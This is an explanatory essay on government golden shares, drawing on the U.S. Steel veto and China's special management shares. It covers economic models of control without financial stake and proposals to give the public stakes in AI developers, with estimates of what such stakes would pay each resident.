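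A veto can influence a company even if the government never uses it. This informal influence is hard to check because a phone call may not leave a record of what the company proposed and why the government objected, as a written refusal would. It is also unclear whether such talks stay within the list of matters the government can veto. Lutnick's description of officials "just chatting" with the company about growing instead of cutting could cover almost anything.

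*Tools of Statecraft* presents this flexibility as the main advantage of a golden share over a fixed rule. A company can ask for consent and explain why circumstances have changed, whereas a conventional security agreement usually only lists what the company may and may not do. The point is fair when the alternative is a 25-page list of conditions that nobody can waive. But an agreement could also let an agency grant exceptions under published criteria, which would provide flexibility without depending so much on one official's discretion.

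### China's 1% stakes

The Chinese state has acquired similar influence over private internet companies through stakes of about 1%, which it calls "special management shares". They came into use around 2015, and in May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, ordered all providers of internet news services to adopt them, as Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) explains.

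The best-known case is ByteDance, the parent of the video app TikTok. In April 2021 a company owned by three state entities bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, since renamed Beijing Douyin Information Service. One of the three was an investment vehicle of the Cyberspace Administration. The buyer paid RMB 2 million, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The price was exactly 1% of the subsidiary's registered capital and bore no relation to the market value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

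The state's stake in the ByteDance subsidiary does not extend to TikTok (Euronews, 2021). It probably doesn't earn the state much, because contracts rather than shares link the subsidiary to its parent (Fortune, 2023), and such contracts usually pass most of the profits to the parent.

The state's influence comes from the terms of the purchase, which gave it a board seat. Without those terms, 1% of the votes would be useless too. The seat went to an official named Wu Shugang. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a *Financial Times* report that Wu has a say over business strategy. Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, told Global Finance that the stakes in ByteDance and Sina, the company behind the social network Weibo, had let the government appoint a director, veto important corporate decisions and have "a more direct say over content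 issues".

In January 2023 an entity under the regulator's investment fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, and the subsidiary appointed a new director. People involved said the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser UCWeb, NZ Herald reports.

There is little research on the effects of these shares. Most of it describes what officials may do, relies on company records, observers or unnamed insiders, and doesn't compare what happened at companies with and without a state shareholder. For example, Datenna's *China's crackdown on Big Tech* connects the golden share in Weibo's main operating company with strict content regulations in 2021, but such regulations can change a platform's behaviour whether or not the state owns part of it. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from Chinese app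 stores, although it held no golden share in Didi.

It is therefore hard to say how much the shares add to the state's existing powers. ByteDance would have strong reasons to listen to its regulator even if Wu had no board seat. The shares probably help most with timing, because an official on the board can hear about a new product and object before its launch, while an outside regulator might find out only afterward. A say over content would also reach much further into daily operations than most of the U.S. Steel vetoes do.

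### What a golden share cannot do

A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel produces no revenue on its own, because it pays no dividends and its terms forbid the government from selling it. If Nippon Steel's investments make the company more profitable, the government will collect more tax, but it would have done so without the share. The government could perhaps ask the company for a payment in return for permission to close a plant, but that would give it a reason to approve the closures that it created the veto to prevent.

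A golden share also doesn't let its holder order new investments. Nippon Steel promised to put about $11 billion into U.S. Steel by 2028, and the golden share lets the government stop the company from reducing or delaying those projects, but it doesn't let the government add others. When a reporter asked Lutnick whether officials had encouraged U.S. Steel to reopen its tin mill in Gary, Indiana, he said he would leave such details to Burritt. Even the promised investments depend on someone having the money. A veto over closures can force an owner to accept losses for a time, but it doesn't provide cash if the owner runs out.

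The golden share also does not prevent Nippon Steel from moving work to non-union plants, as Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) points out. The United Steelworkers union had opposed the takeover partly because it feared such a move. It had to bargain for protection itself, and after its old contract expired in September 2026, it reached a tentative new one that includes $4.5 billion of investment at union-represented sites. WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reports the union's view that this gives workers more security than the national security agreement alone. Some of the money may overlap with the $11 billion, but the union won a commitment about where the company would spend it.

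A longer list of vetoes would close some gaps but restrict the company further. Labour experts told Bloomberg Law, in an article that Portside republished, that the existing vetoes already make it harder for U.S. Steel to change its investment plans when the economy changes, and that this could make it more cautious about raising wages. Broad wording can also weaken a veto. The veto over sourcing exempts changes meant to benefit the company, and U.S. Steel could say that about almost any change. Anyone drafting a golden share for an AI developer would face the same trade-offs, and the developer's decisions would be harder to foresee than the closure of a steel plant.

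Control can also weaken over time. Several of the golden share's most important vetoes have end dates, although Lutnick has described the share as perpetual. The ban on cutting base salaries ends in June 2030, and the protection for most plants ends in June 2035. Under the June 2025 charter, U.S. Steel can close Granite City from 18 June 2027 without asking for consent.

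## What happens when control and financial stake are separated

The US government bears almost none of the cost of keeping the Granite City plant open, because its golden share gives it no part of U.S. Steel's profits. Economists tend to distrust separating control from financial stake. Their standard argument is that a controller who bears little of a company's losses will make decisions that are bad for the other owners.

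### How much loss a controller will accept

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, express this argument as a formula. They imagine a controller whom nobody can vote out and who must choose between two projects. The worse project brings the controller a larger private benefit, perhaps a contract for another business the controller owns. A project's total value is the cash it produces for all shareholders plus the controller's private benefit.

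Suppose the controller has 10% of the cash flows and the worse project brings an extra private benefit of $10 million. If that project also produces $60 million less cash, the controller loses $6 million as a shareholder but still comes out $4 million ahead, while the other shareholders lose $54 million. Only when the cash loss reaches $100 million does the controller's part of it cancel the benefit. The value lost overall is then $90 million, because the controller's gain offsets $10 million of the loss. More generally, a controller with a share *a* of the cash flows prefers the worse project whenever

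$$\text{value lost} < \frac{1-a}{a} \times \text{extra private benefit}$$

With an extra private benefit of $10 million, the limits are:

| Controller's share of cash flows | Limit on value lost overall | Limit on cash lost by all shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | $10 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $90 million | $100 million |
| 5% | $190 million | $200 million |

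The problem gets worse quickly at small stakes. A fall from 50% to 40% raises the limit on lost value by $5 million, while a fall from 10% to 5% raises it by $100 million. Stakes this small occur in practice. *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) discusses controllers who could keep control with less than 5%.

The same reasoning applies to selling assets and paying dividends. If an asset gives the controller a private benefit worth 5% of the asset's value, a controller with half the cash-flow rights will sell only for at least 5% more than the asset is worth. A controller with a tenth of the rights will require at least 45% more. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect companies whose controllers hold a small share of the cash-flow rights to hoard cash and grow too large. A government with a passive stake in such a company would bear part of the loss from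 a bad project and might wait a long time for a dividend.

The formula gives the largest loss a controller would accept if nothing else restrained the controller. Bebchuk and colleagues name two restraints, the law and the controller's reputation. Reputation matters because a company whose controller has treated shareholders badly will get a lower price the next time it sells shares. In a comment printed with the paper, the finance professor Dennis Sheehan adds that American majority shareholders often hold 60% to 80% of a company when 50.1% would be enough for control, which would be unlikely if they mainly wanted to exploit the other owners. He also suspects that investors pay less for low-vote shares because of the risk.

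These restraints are weaker for a government with a golden share. It doesn't raise money from investors in the company, so it has less reason to worry about the price of the next share issue. Its share of the cash flows is zero, and as *a* approaches zero the limit in the formula grows without bound, so in principle any private benefit would outweigh any loss. But a veto confines the damage, because its holder can block a good plan but can't make the company adopt a bad one.

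Counting the 21% tax on profits as a cash-flow stake lowers the tolerated loss for a $10 million benefit to about $38 million. But the official who decides whether to use the veto doesn't receive the tax revenue. The same difficulty arises when a state owns a company outright. With *a* at 100%, the formula predicts no waste, but state-owned companies usually have some.

### When politicians bargain with companies

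In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) cite figures showing that public agencies providing American municipal services typically employed 20% to 30% more people than private contractors for the same output. They argue that ministers know about such waste and accept it because the extra jobs win political support. Their model therefore divides the state into two actors, a politician who wants votes and a Treasury that receives and pays out the money.

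The third party is the company's manager, who acts for the private shareholders. The politician and the manager bargain over the number of unneeded workers, *L*, each of whom costs the company a wage *w*. The politician can offer a subsidy from the Treasury, and either side can bribe the other. Their payoffs are

$$\text{Politician: } B(L) - C(T) + b$$

$$\text{Manager: } s\pi + T - wL - b$$

Here *B*(*L*) is what the extra jobs are worth to the politician, and *T* is the subsidy, less what the Treasury gets back as a shareholder. *C*(*T*) is the political cost of the subsidy, which is generally lower than the subsidy because the politician is spending the public's money. *b* is the bribe from manager to politician, and is negative if the politician pays the manager. π is the company's profit before it hires anyone it doesn't need, and *s* is the private shareholders' part of that profit.

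The politician always decides on the subsidy, but either side may have the right to decide on staffing. Combined with the ownership of the cash flows, this gives four kinds of company:

| | Treasury has most of the cash flows | Private shareholders have most of the cash flows |
|---|---|---|
| **Politician decides staffing** | Traditional state company | Private company under political control |
| **Manager decides staffing** | State company run at arm's length | Ordinary private company |

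A golden share with a veto over plant closures moves a company towards the top right cell.

If the politician and the manager can bribe each other freely, the division of rights makes no difference to staffing. Suppose an unneeded worker costs the company $50,000 a year and is worth $30,000 a year to the politician. If the politician decides staffing, the manager can pay him $40,000 to let the worker go, and each side gains $10,000. If the manager decides, the worker goes anyway, because the politician won't pay $50,000 for something he values at $30,000. If the worker were worth $70,000 to the politician, the company would keep the worker in both cases, and the right to decide would only determine who had to pay whom. Who owns the profits doesn't affect staffing either. The two sides also take money from the Treasury until taking another dollar would do the politician a dollar's worth of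 political damage. Taxpayers take no part in the bargaining, so the result suits the politician and the manager but not the public.

In reality bribery is usually illegal and no court will enforce the bargain, so a politician can take the money and later demand the jobs again. Shleifer and Vishny therefore also solve the model without bribes, and in that version control matters a great deal. A politician who decides staffing pushes for hiring until the company's private owners have nothing left to gain from it. If a manager decides instead, the company hires fewer unneeded workers, and the politician has to buy each of those jobs with subsidies.

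In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a company controlled by a politician keeps more unneeded jobs when private shareholders receive a larger share of the profits. At a traditional state company, the politician has to pay for extra jobs with public money, which the finance ministry may resist giving up. At a private company under political control, the shareholders pay. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that politicians who control a company prefer private investors to own its cash flows, because Treasury ownership leaves less for the politicians to extract. Political control without cash-flow rights is therefore the worst combination for shareholders. The U.S. Steel vetoes give the government far less control than the model assumes, but the incentive is similar, since saving jobs at Granite City costs the government's budget nothing.

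When the manager decides staffing, who owns the profits again makes no difference in the basic model. The manager gets the same share of them with or without a deal, so that share does not affect the bargaining. The paper calls this result implausible and adds a "decency" constraint, under which a government cannot openly subsidise a company whose shareholders are already doing well. The owners of a very profitable company then have no reason to accept unneeded workers, because the government cannot fully compensate them. A passive public stake of 5% or 10% would hardly weaken their resistance, because they would still own nearly all of the profits.

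The model also predicts that companies under political control pay larger bribes if private shareholders own more of the profits, because there is more private money to extract. *State Ownership and Corruption* (Billon and Gillanders, 2015) tested a simplified version. A 1% increase in state ownership was associated with a company making $125 less in informal payments a year. This is consistent with the prediction, although state-owned companies may pay fewer bribes for other reasons, such as better connections.

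Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that their model assumes what politicians want instead of deriving it from how politicians win and keep office. A politician who gained nothing from extra jobs would not ask for any, whoever held the rights.

### What happens to company value

In *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (2002), Claessens, Djankov and colleagues tested whether a wedge between control rights and cash-flow rights lowers a company's share price. They studied 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies in 1996, excluding financial companies and regulated utilities. Wedges are common there because families often control companies through long chains of other companies. The researchers used each company's market-to-book ratio, which compares its market value with the value of the assets in its accounts.

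Investors valued companies more highly when the largest shareholder had a larger share of the cash flows, and less highly when its share of the votes exceeded its cash-flow share (the wedge). An increase of one standard deviation in the cash-flow share, a typical difference between companies, went with a valuation ratio about 6.4% above the average. An increase of one standard deviation in the wedge went with a ratio about 5.3% below the average. Most of the discount came from wedges above about 15 percentage points, where the ratio was 0.126 lower, compared with an average of roughly 1.4. Smaller wedges had no clear effect.

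The study covers a single year, and its variables together explain only about 7% of the differences in value. The wedge may not have caused the discount, because owners who thought their company was overvalued might have sold shares and kept their votes before the price fell. The researchers think this is unlikely because ownership in the region changed slowly. The wedge was associated with lower valuations in all eight economies, but the result was statistically significant in only four.

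The state was the largest shareholder in only 111 of the companies, most of them in Singapore. These companies also had lower valuations when the state's votes exceeded its cash-flow share, but the statistical support was weaker than for family companies. In Singapore, a larger cash-flow share for the main shareholder went with a lower valuation, an unexpected result that disappeared when the researchers removed the state-controlled companies. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's view that profits paid to a Treasury do not restrain politicians as profits paid to a family restrain the family. Across all eight economies, however, a larger state share of the cash flows went with a higher valuation, as it did for other owners. The sample is too small to settle whether cash-flow rights restrain the state as they do families.

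European governments have often separated the two rights by selling most of a company and keeping control. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) traced the ownership of 141 companies that governments in developed economies had privatised before 1997. At the end of 2000, governments still controlled 62.4% of them through large blocks of votes or golden shares. Direct holdings were a poor measure of this control. The German state directly owned 1.77% of the airline Lufthansa at the end of 1996, but it controlled 50.7% of the votes, including those held through state-controlled banks and companies.

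Governments in common-law countries such as Britain tended to use golden shares, while those in civil-law countries tended to keep large stakes. Bortolotti and Faccio define golden shares broadly, to include vetoes, the right to appoint directors, and fixed limits on how many shares or votes any other investor may hold. Their 62.4% figure therefore includes some companies in which the government could probably do little more than hinder a takeover. At the other extreme, some Turkish golden shares involved the government in everyday management.

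*Reluctant Privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2004), an earlier paper on a sample of the same size, found no obvious penalty for keeping control. The market-to-book ratios of privatised companies moved towards those of a comparison group over time, whether or not governments gave up control. This seems hard to reconcile with the East Asian discount. In a working paper, Bortolotti and Faccio (2006) suggest that the explanation is bailouts, which companies still under government control received more often. Investors may put up with political interference if they expect taxpayers to rescue the company. Part of the share price would then reflect a subsidy, so a healthy price wouldn't show that state control is harmless.

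There is much less research on golden shares by themselves. *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies*, by the consultancy Oxera, says that direct evidence is limited and draws mostly on studies of privatisation in general. Those studies found that companies performed better after the state gave up ownership and control together, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from giving up control.

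### When shareholders are meant to lose

These studies all measure control by its effect on the company's performance or its value to investors. That is reasonable if the controller is a family or a founder, but a state may want control to protect people outside the company. An aviation authority that grounds an unsafe aircraft to prevent a crash costs the airline money, and few people would want the authority to own airline shares so that it bore part of the loss.

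Shleifer and Vishny allow for this in a footnote, saying that the politician's aim could be something socially good, such as low pollution. The mathematics stays the same, but the lost profit is no longer necessarily a waste. The Granite City decision can be read either way, since it helped the workers and also let the administration claim credit. A fall in a company's value is therefore not enough evidence to distinguish protection from patronage.

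An official who can veto a company's decisions but has no financial stake in it may block products whose profits exceed the harm they do. Suppose a product would earn the company $100 million but do $30 million of harm to other people. An official who counts the harm in full but receives none of the profit would block the launch. An official who personally received half the profit would weigh $50 million against $30 million and allow it. If the harm were $300 million, the official with half the profit would still block the launch, but an investor who cared only about money would allow it, whatever the size of their stake.

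A financial stake makes a cautious controller take the company's losses more seriously, but it doesn't make an indifferent controller care about outsiders. A larger stake makes matters worse if the controller already gives outsiders too little weight. Public shareholding is also a poor way to create this incentive, because the profits go to the Treasury, not the official with the veto. It may also tempt the government to permit a harmful product for the revenue.

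A controller with little or no financial stake needs another reason to use its power well. The most useful safeguard is probably a narrow mandate. U.S. Steel's charter lists the decisions that need consent, but a mandate would also define which harms justify a refusal. If an official could refuse consent only to protect the supply of steel for the armed forces, the company could challenge a veto used to save jobs before an election as an abuse of power.

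Courts can enforce a mandate if it is precise enough for a judge to test. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. According to Bortolotti and Faccio, a minister could block large shareholdings and the sale of certain strategic assets, and the court objected that the rules gave no precise criteria. On the same day it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies, where the minister had to act within a short deadline and give reasons connected with the energy supply, which a court could review. The judges were protecting the free movement of capital within the European Union, but their test would also make it harder for ministers to use a veto for patronage. The test would be less effective in national security cases, because judges often defer to the government's assessment of a threat.

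To make its decisions public, a government would need to keep a written record of each one. It could publish each request for consent, its answer and its reasons, along with an estimate of what a refusal would cost the company. The estimate is important because the cost of a veto, unlike that of a subsidy, doesn't appear in any public budget. Some security decisions would have to stay secret, but a legislative committee could still examine them.

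Elections are a less dependable check. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, competition for votes increases the number of unneeded jobs, because each job becomes more valuable to politicians. They add that competition over lower taxes would probably have the opposite effect. Workers at a threatened plant know who saved their jobs, while the people who pay for the rescue may be scattered or, like U.S. Steel's Japanese owner, have no vote. Voters can punish a government that lets a company cause a visible disaster, but they are much less likely to reward one that prevented a disaster, since they may never learn how close it came.

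## Which rights serve the sharing of AI gains

For people to share in the profits of AI developers, the state needs cash-flow rights, which bring in the money, and a payout rule, a law that sets how much is paid out each year and to whom. Without a payout rule, a public fund could grow for decades while citizens received nothing, or a government could spend the proceeds as it liked.

Votes help share AI gains only insofar as they protect shareholders' financial returns. Equal treatment on dividends and a class vote on harmful charter changes would give a small holder most of that protection. Some large investors seem content without ordinary voting rights. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold about $26 billion of its non-voting Class N stock to seven companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, at $83 a share. The public paid the same price for shares with votes. This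 is weak evidence that votes are worthless, because five of the seven companies had other reasons to invest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that they already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Still, a public fund with 5% of the votes couldn't make the board declare a dividend.

### The proposals so far

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas that included a Public Wealth Fund. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes it as a national investment fund that would give all citizens a share in growth driven by AI. According to a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold diversified, long-term assets in both AI companies and the wider set of businesses that adopt AI. It could pay its returns directly to citizens.

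OpenAI left open where the fund's first money would come from and did not offer any of its own shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In August the company awarded $1 million in grants to 14 outside projects, listed in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One will compare social wealth funds with other forms of broad ownership, and another will study how to tax an economy in which AI has changed who earns what. Their results are due in 2027.

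By June senior officials were talking with AI companies about actual shares. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, cites a report by the news site NOTUS that the talks centred on companies giving equity voluntarily, with the returns funding public purposes and possibly a household dividend. Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. Trump spoke of giving "pieces" of AI companies to the American public, and Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that he was enthusiastic about the idea later that month.

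Reportedly, the Treasury wanted to put the shares in investment accounts for children, and the Commerce Department wanted to put them in a sovereign wealth fund. That choice largely determines the payout rule. The government already has suitable accounts, Trump Accounts, and The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically. Five per cent of OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, would give each of them about $710. A later government would find it hard to take the money back, because each child owns the account.

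But children generally can't withdraw anything before they turn 18, and adults who lose their jobs to AI would get nothing. The 2025 law that created the accounts also limits them to broad, low-cost funds of US shares, so the government would have to sell the developers' shares first or ask Congress to change the rules. A sovereign wealth fund could pay people of any age and keep the shares indefinitely, but a later Congress could redirect the money.

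In July the *Financial Times* reported a more specific idea from Altman, that OpenAI and other leading developers, including Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, each give 5% of their equity to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of that state's oil revenue. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* reports that the talks were at a very early stage and that any deal would need approval from Congress. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a source told Reuters Anthropic hadn't discussed government ownership with the administration. The idea is close to a pure money claim. Chivers (2026),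 in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, contrasts it with Senator Bernie Sanders's call for half of the equity and seats on the boards.

Trump has since commented further but has not offered a plan. He said "I might" about OpenAI and Anthropic in September, then told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading, CBS News reports. A day later he said it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid. That is a good argument against a rescue, but a government that wants to share gains should prefer companies that don't need one. The price matters more. If the government bought Nvidia shares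 at the market price, taxpayers would get only what any other investor gets.

At the start of December 2026, no AI developer had publicly agreed to give the government shares, and no national fund existed to hold them. Democrats, who take control of Congress in 2027, are more likely to begin by investigating the stakes the government already has.

The companies' own promises to give away shares are firmer. In October Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had yet to announce. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold rise would allow five additions, for a total of 15%. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) valued the first 5% at $75 billion to $100 billion on paper.

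This is a large gift, but it gives the public no cash-flow rights. Anthropic owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. Under American law, a private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, but a limited liability company has no such duty, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Anthropic could therefore hold the shares for years without paying anyone. Elon Musk responded with a pledge to give one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. At about $146 a share, this would cost him some $10.7 billion, roughly 1% of his holding. The payout rule is very simple, because each child would own the share and receive whatever it earns.

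### What 5% would pay each person

The United States has about 342 million residents. If the government had 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion and shared out the whole stake at once, each of them would get

$$\frac{0.05 \times \$852 \text{ billion}}{342 \text{ million}} \approx \$125$$

If it kept the stake and paid out 5% of its value each year, the payment would be about $6 a year. The table repeats the calculation for larger stakes.

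| The public owns 5% of | Value of the stake | Paid out once, per resident | Paid at 5% a year, per resident | Same, after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 | $62 |
| OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 | $10 | $102 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.9 trillion | $145 billion | $424 | $21 | $212 |
| Five leading developers at $10 trillion | $500 billion | $1,460 | $73 | $730 |

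The $1.4 trillion is the valuation OpenAI has been seeking in a new funding round, CoinGape reports, but investors are not known to have paid that price. Anthropic accounts for the other $1.5 trillion in the third row. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives that figure for its value at the offering price, including staff stock options and similar claims. Without them, it is $1.1 trillion. The $10 trillion in the last row is a round assumption for the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Much of the last three companies' value comes from advertising, rockets and other businesses, so a fund with 5% of them would also own a lot besides AI.

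At today's values, none of the yearly payments would change anyone's life. If the five developers grew tenfold in value, they would pay a family of four about $2,900 a year, a meaningful sum but far too little to replace a lost wage. They would then be worth $100 trillion together, more than three times what the US economy produces in a year.

These sums are a little too high, because they leave out dilution and the shares the fund would have to sell to raise the cash. If the developers issued 3% more shares every year, dilution alone would make the payments about a quarter smaller after ten years.

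Alaska's fund can pay much more because it holds far more per person. It has more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each, compared with $125 for each American from the OpenAI stake. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025.

Alaska's way of filling the fund also differs from Altman's idea. The state's constitution sends at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues, mostly royalties, to the fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Oil companies owe royalties on what they produce, even in years when they lose money. Alaskans' dividends don't depend on the share prices of a handful of oil producers. Applied literally to AI, the Alaskan model would be a levy on AI companies that feeds a diversified fund, which is closer to OpenAI's April paper than to the 5% stakes.

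Alaska law limits what the government takes from the state's fund each year to about 5% of the fund's average value over several years, so a market crash reduces the withdrawal gradually. But the legislature decides how much of the withdrawal goes to dividends and how much to public services. In 2017 the state's supreme court held that the dividend depends on a yearly vote by lawmakers, even though state law contains a formula for it. If Congress also kept half of a federal fund's payout for the budget, each payment in the table would be half as large.

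### Taxes, levies and a fund that owns the whole market

The economist Dean Baker likens the corporate tax to a non-voting share of profits, and the comparison helps put the 5% idea in proportion. Because the 21% tax comes out first, a 5% holder's claim on a company's pre-tax profit is

$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.21) \approx 4\%$$

Raising the tax rate from 21% to 25% would therefore take about as much of OpenAI's profits as a 5% stake. The increase would also apply to Nvidia, and to a bank that uses AI to cut its costs.

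The corporate tax brings in nothing until a company has taxable profits. HeadTopics' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the same months, so most of the loss must come from items outside the company's ordinary business. Taxable income follows different rules from either figure. But companies can set past tax losses against later profits and deduct much of what they pay staff in shares, so a developer may owe little federal tax for some years after it becomes profitable. A multinational can also shift profits to low-tax countries.

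Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies, as Chivers notes. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, so at that pace a 5% levy on revenue would raise about $4 billion a year, or $12 per resident. A 5% stake in Anthropic, with 5% of the stake's value paid out each year, would bring $11 per resident. The levy would bring in cash even if the company made a loss, but a company with thin margins might have to raise its prices or cut research to pay it.

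A levy on AI revenue would require lawmakers to define that revenue, and companies could avoid the levy by classifying their earnings as something else. Google, for example, could argue that an AI model built into its search engine earns advertising revenue. The government already has a narrower levy. Under a January 2026 rule, it takes a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, 15% to 20% according to Mint. Those sales are easy to identify because the seller needs a licence for them, but the levy would raise nothing if China stopped buying the chips.

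Altman has also proposed a levy that companies would pay in shares. As Gardels describes it, companies above a certain valuation would owe 2.5% of their market value each year and would hand it over in stock. If the fund sold nothing and the transfers diluted all holders equally, its stake after *n* years would be

$$1 - 0.975^n$$

The yearly levy would add up to about 5% of a company's shares after two years, 22% after ten and 40% after twenty. The 5% that Altman reportedly offered in 2026 therefore equals about two years of the tax he had proposed earlier. The levy would bring in more as companies rose in value, whether or not they made profits, but a company might stay below the threshold by splitting itself up, and officials would have to estimate the value of private companies. It is also the only proposal here for sharing money in which voting rights would soon matter. A fund with 22%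 of the votes could dominate elections at many companies, so a government that only wanted the money should take non-voting stock from the start.

The fourth option is a fund that owns a slice of every listed company. Retirement savings already do some of this. HeadTopics notes that the Nasdaq-100 now lets some very large new companies join quickly, although an analyst at the brokerage Edward Jones doesn't expect Anthropic to join the S&P 500 before late 2027. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's listing long before any national fund existed. A market-wide fund would own AI developers, chipmakers and the companies that use AI. It would miss any gains made before a company lists, which for OpenAI already exceed a trillion dollars if investors accept the price it wants.

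Such a fund also has to buy its shares. If the government borrowed $42.6 billion at 4% and earned 7% in the market, it would gain about $1.3 billion a year, less than $4 per resident. A donated stake of the same size earning 7% would gain about $3 billion a year, because the government would pay no interest. Whether the shares are donated therefore affects the Treasury's gain more than which shares they are.

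| Claim | Does it pay without profits? | Does it capture rising value? | How can companies avoid it? | Does it reach gains outside the developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of each developer | Yes, if the fund can sell shares | Yes | By issuing new shares cheaply or moving business to a company the fund doesn't own | No |
| Corporate tax | No | Only once profits follow | With deductions or by shifting profits abroad | Yes, at any company with taxable profits |
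| Levy on AI revenue | Yes | Only if sales rise too | By relabelling revenue | Only if the law covers chipmakers and others |
| Whole-market fund | Yes | Yes, once a company is listed | By staying private | Yes, at listed companies |

All four miss most of what users gain. If an accountant uses a cheap AI model to finish a day's work by noon, the benefit goes to her or her clients, not to any shareholder. Income and sales taxes capture a little of it. If competition keeps AI cheap, users could get most of the gains and developers modest profits. The public would be richer, but unevenly, and a fund of developers' shares would do little to reduce that inequality.

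### Betting public money on a few companies

The best argument for direct stakes is that they work as insurance. If AI systems take over paid work, wages and the taxes on them will fall while the developers' profits rise. Shares in those developers would pay people more just when they lose the most. A market-wide fund provides less of this insurance because it also owns the companies that AI drives out of business. Shares are also useful before the profits arrive, because the fund holding them can sell them to investors who expect those profits. And a shareholder owns part of the whole company, wherever it books its income.

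A state fund's shares in AI developers insure workers against lost income only if the developers keep the gains from AI. Cheap, freely available AI models could put translators out of work and also reduce OpenAI's profits, so the fund would lose value just as the translators lost their income. Corporate tax and a market-wide fund would do better in that case, because they would capture part of any profit that went to other companies.

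Critics also object that direct stakes tie the public to a volatile industry. In *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, Wilkins argues that OpenAI would "hitch the public's wellbeing to the boom-and-bust cycles" of technology, and would rather have universal healthcare and affordable housing that don't depend on the stock market. This criticism is a bit unfair to the April paper, which proposed a diversified fund, but it applies much better to the 5% idea. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed the next day at $88.91. On the share count behind the $1.5 trillion valuation, a 5% stake would have lost about $20 billion, or $60 per resident, which is more than five years of payments at the $11 rate. By then the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October.

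The public is already heavily exposed to AI companies through pensions, jobs and tax revenue. In a crash, the fund would shrink just as tax revenue fell and more people needed help.

If the fund received its shares for nothing and they became worthless, citizens would be no poorer than if they had never owned them. The danger comes from what a government might do because it holds the shares, such as promising a fixed yearly payment or rescuing a developer to protect the fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the developers themselves may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit.

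A fund could reduce the risk by selling the donated shares on a fixed schedule, perhaps a tenth of the original holding each year, and buying the whole market with the proceeds. The developers' gift would then supply the money, as oil does in Alaska, without tying the fund permanently to the developers' fortunes. If the payout followed an average value over several years, a bad quarter would hardly affect anyone's payment. But the public would miss much of the gain if the developers did grow tenfold, and would lose some of the insurance against falling wages. A slower schedule would keep more of both. The choice depends on how likely a few developers are to keep most of the profits from AI, which nobody knows yet.

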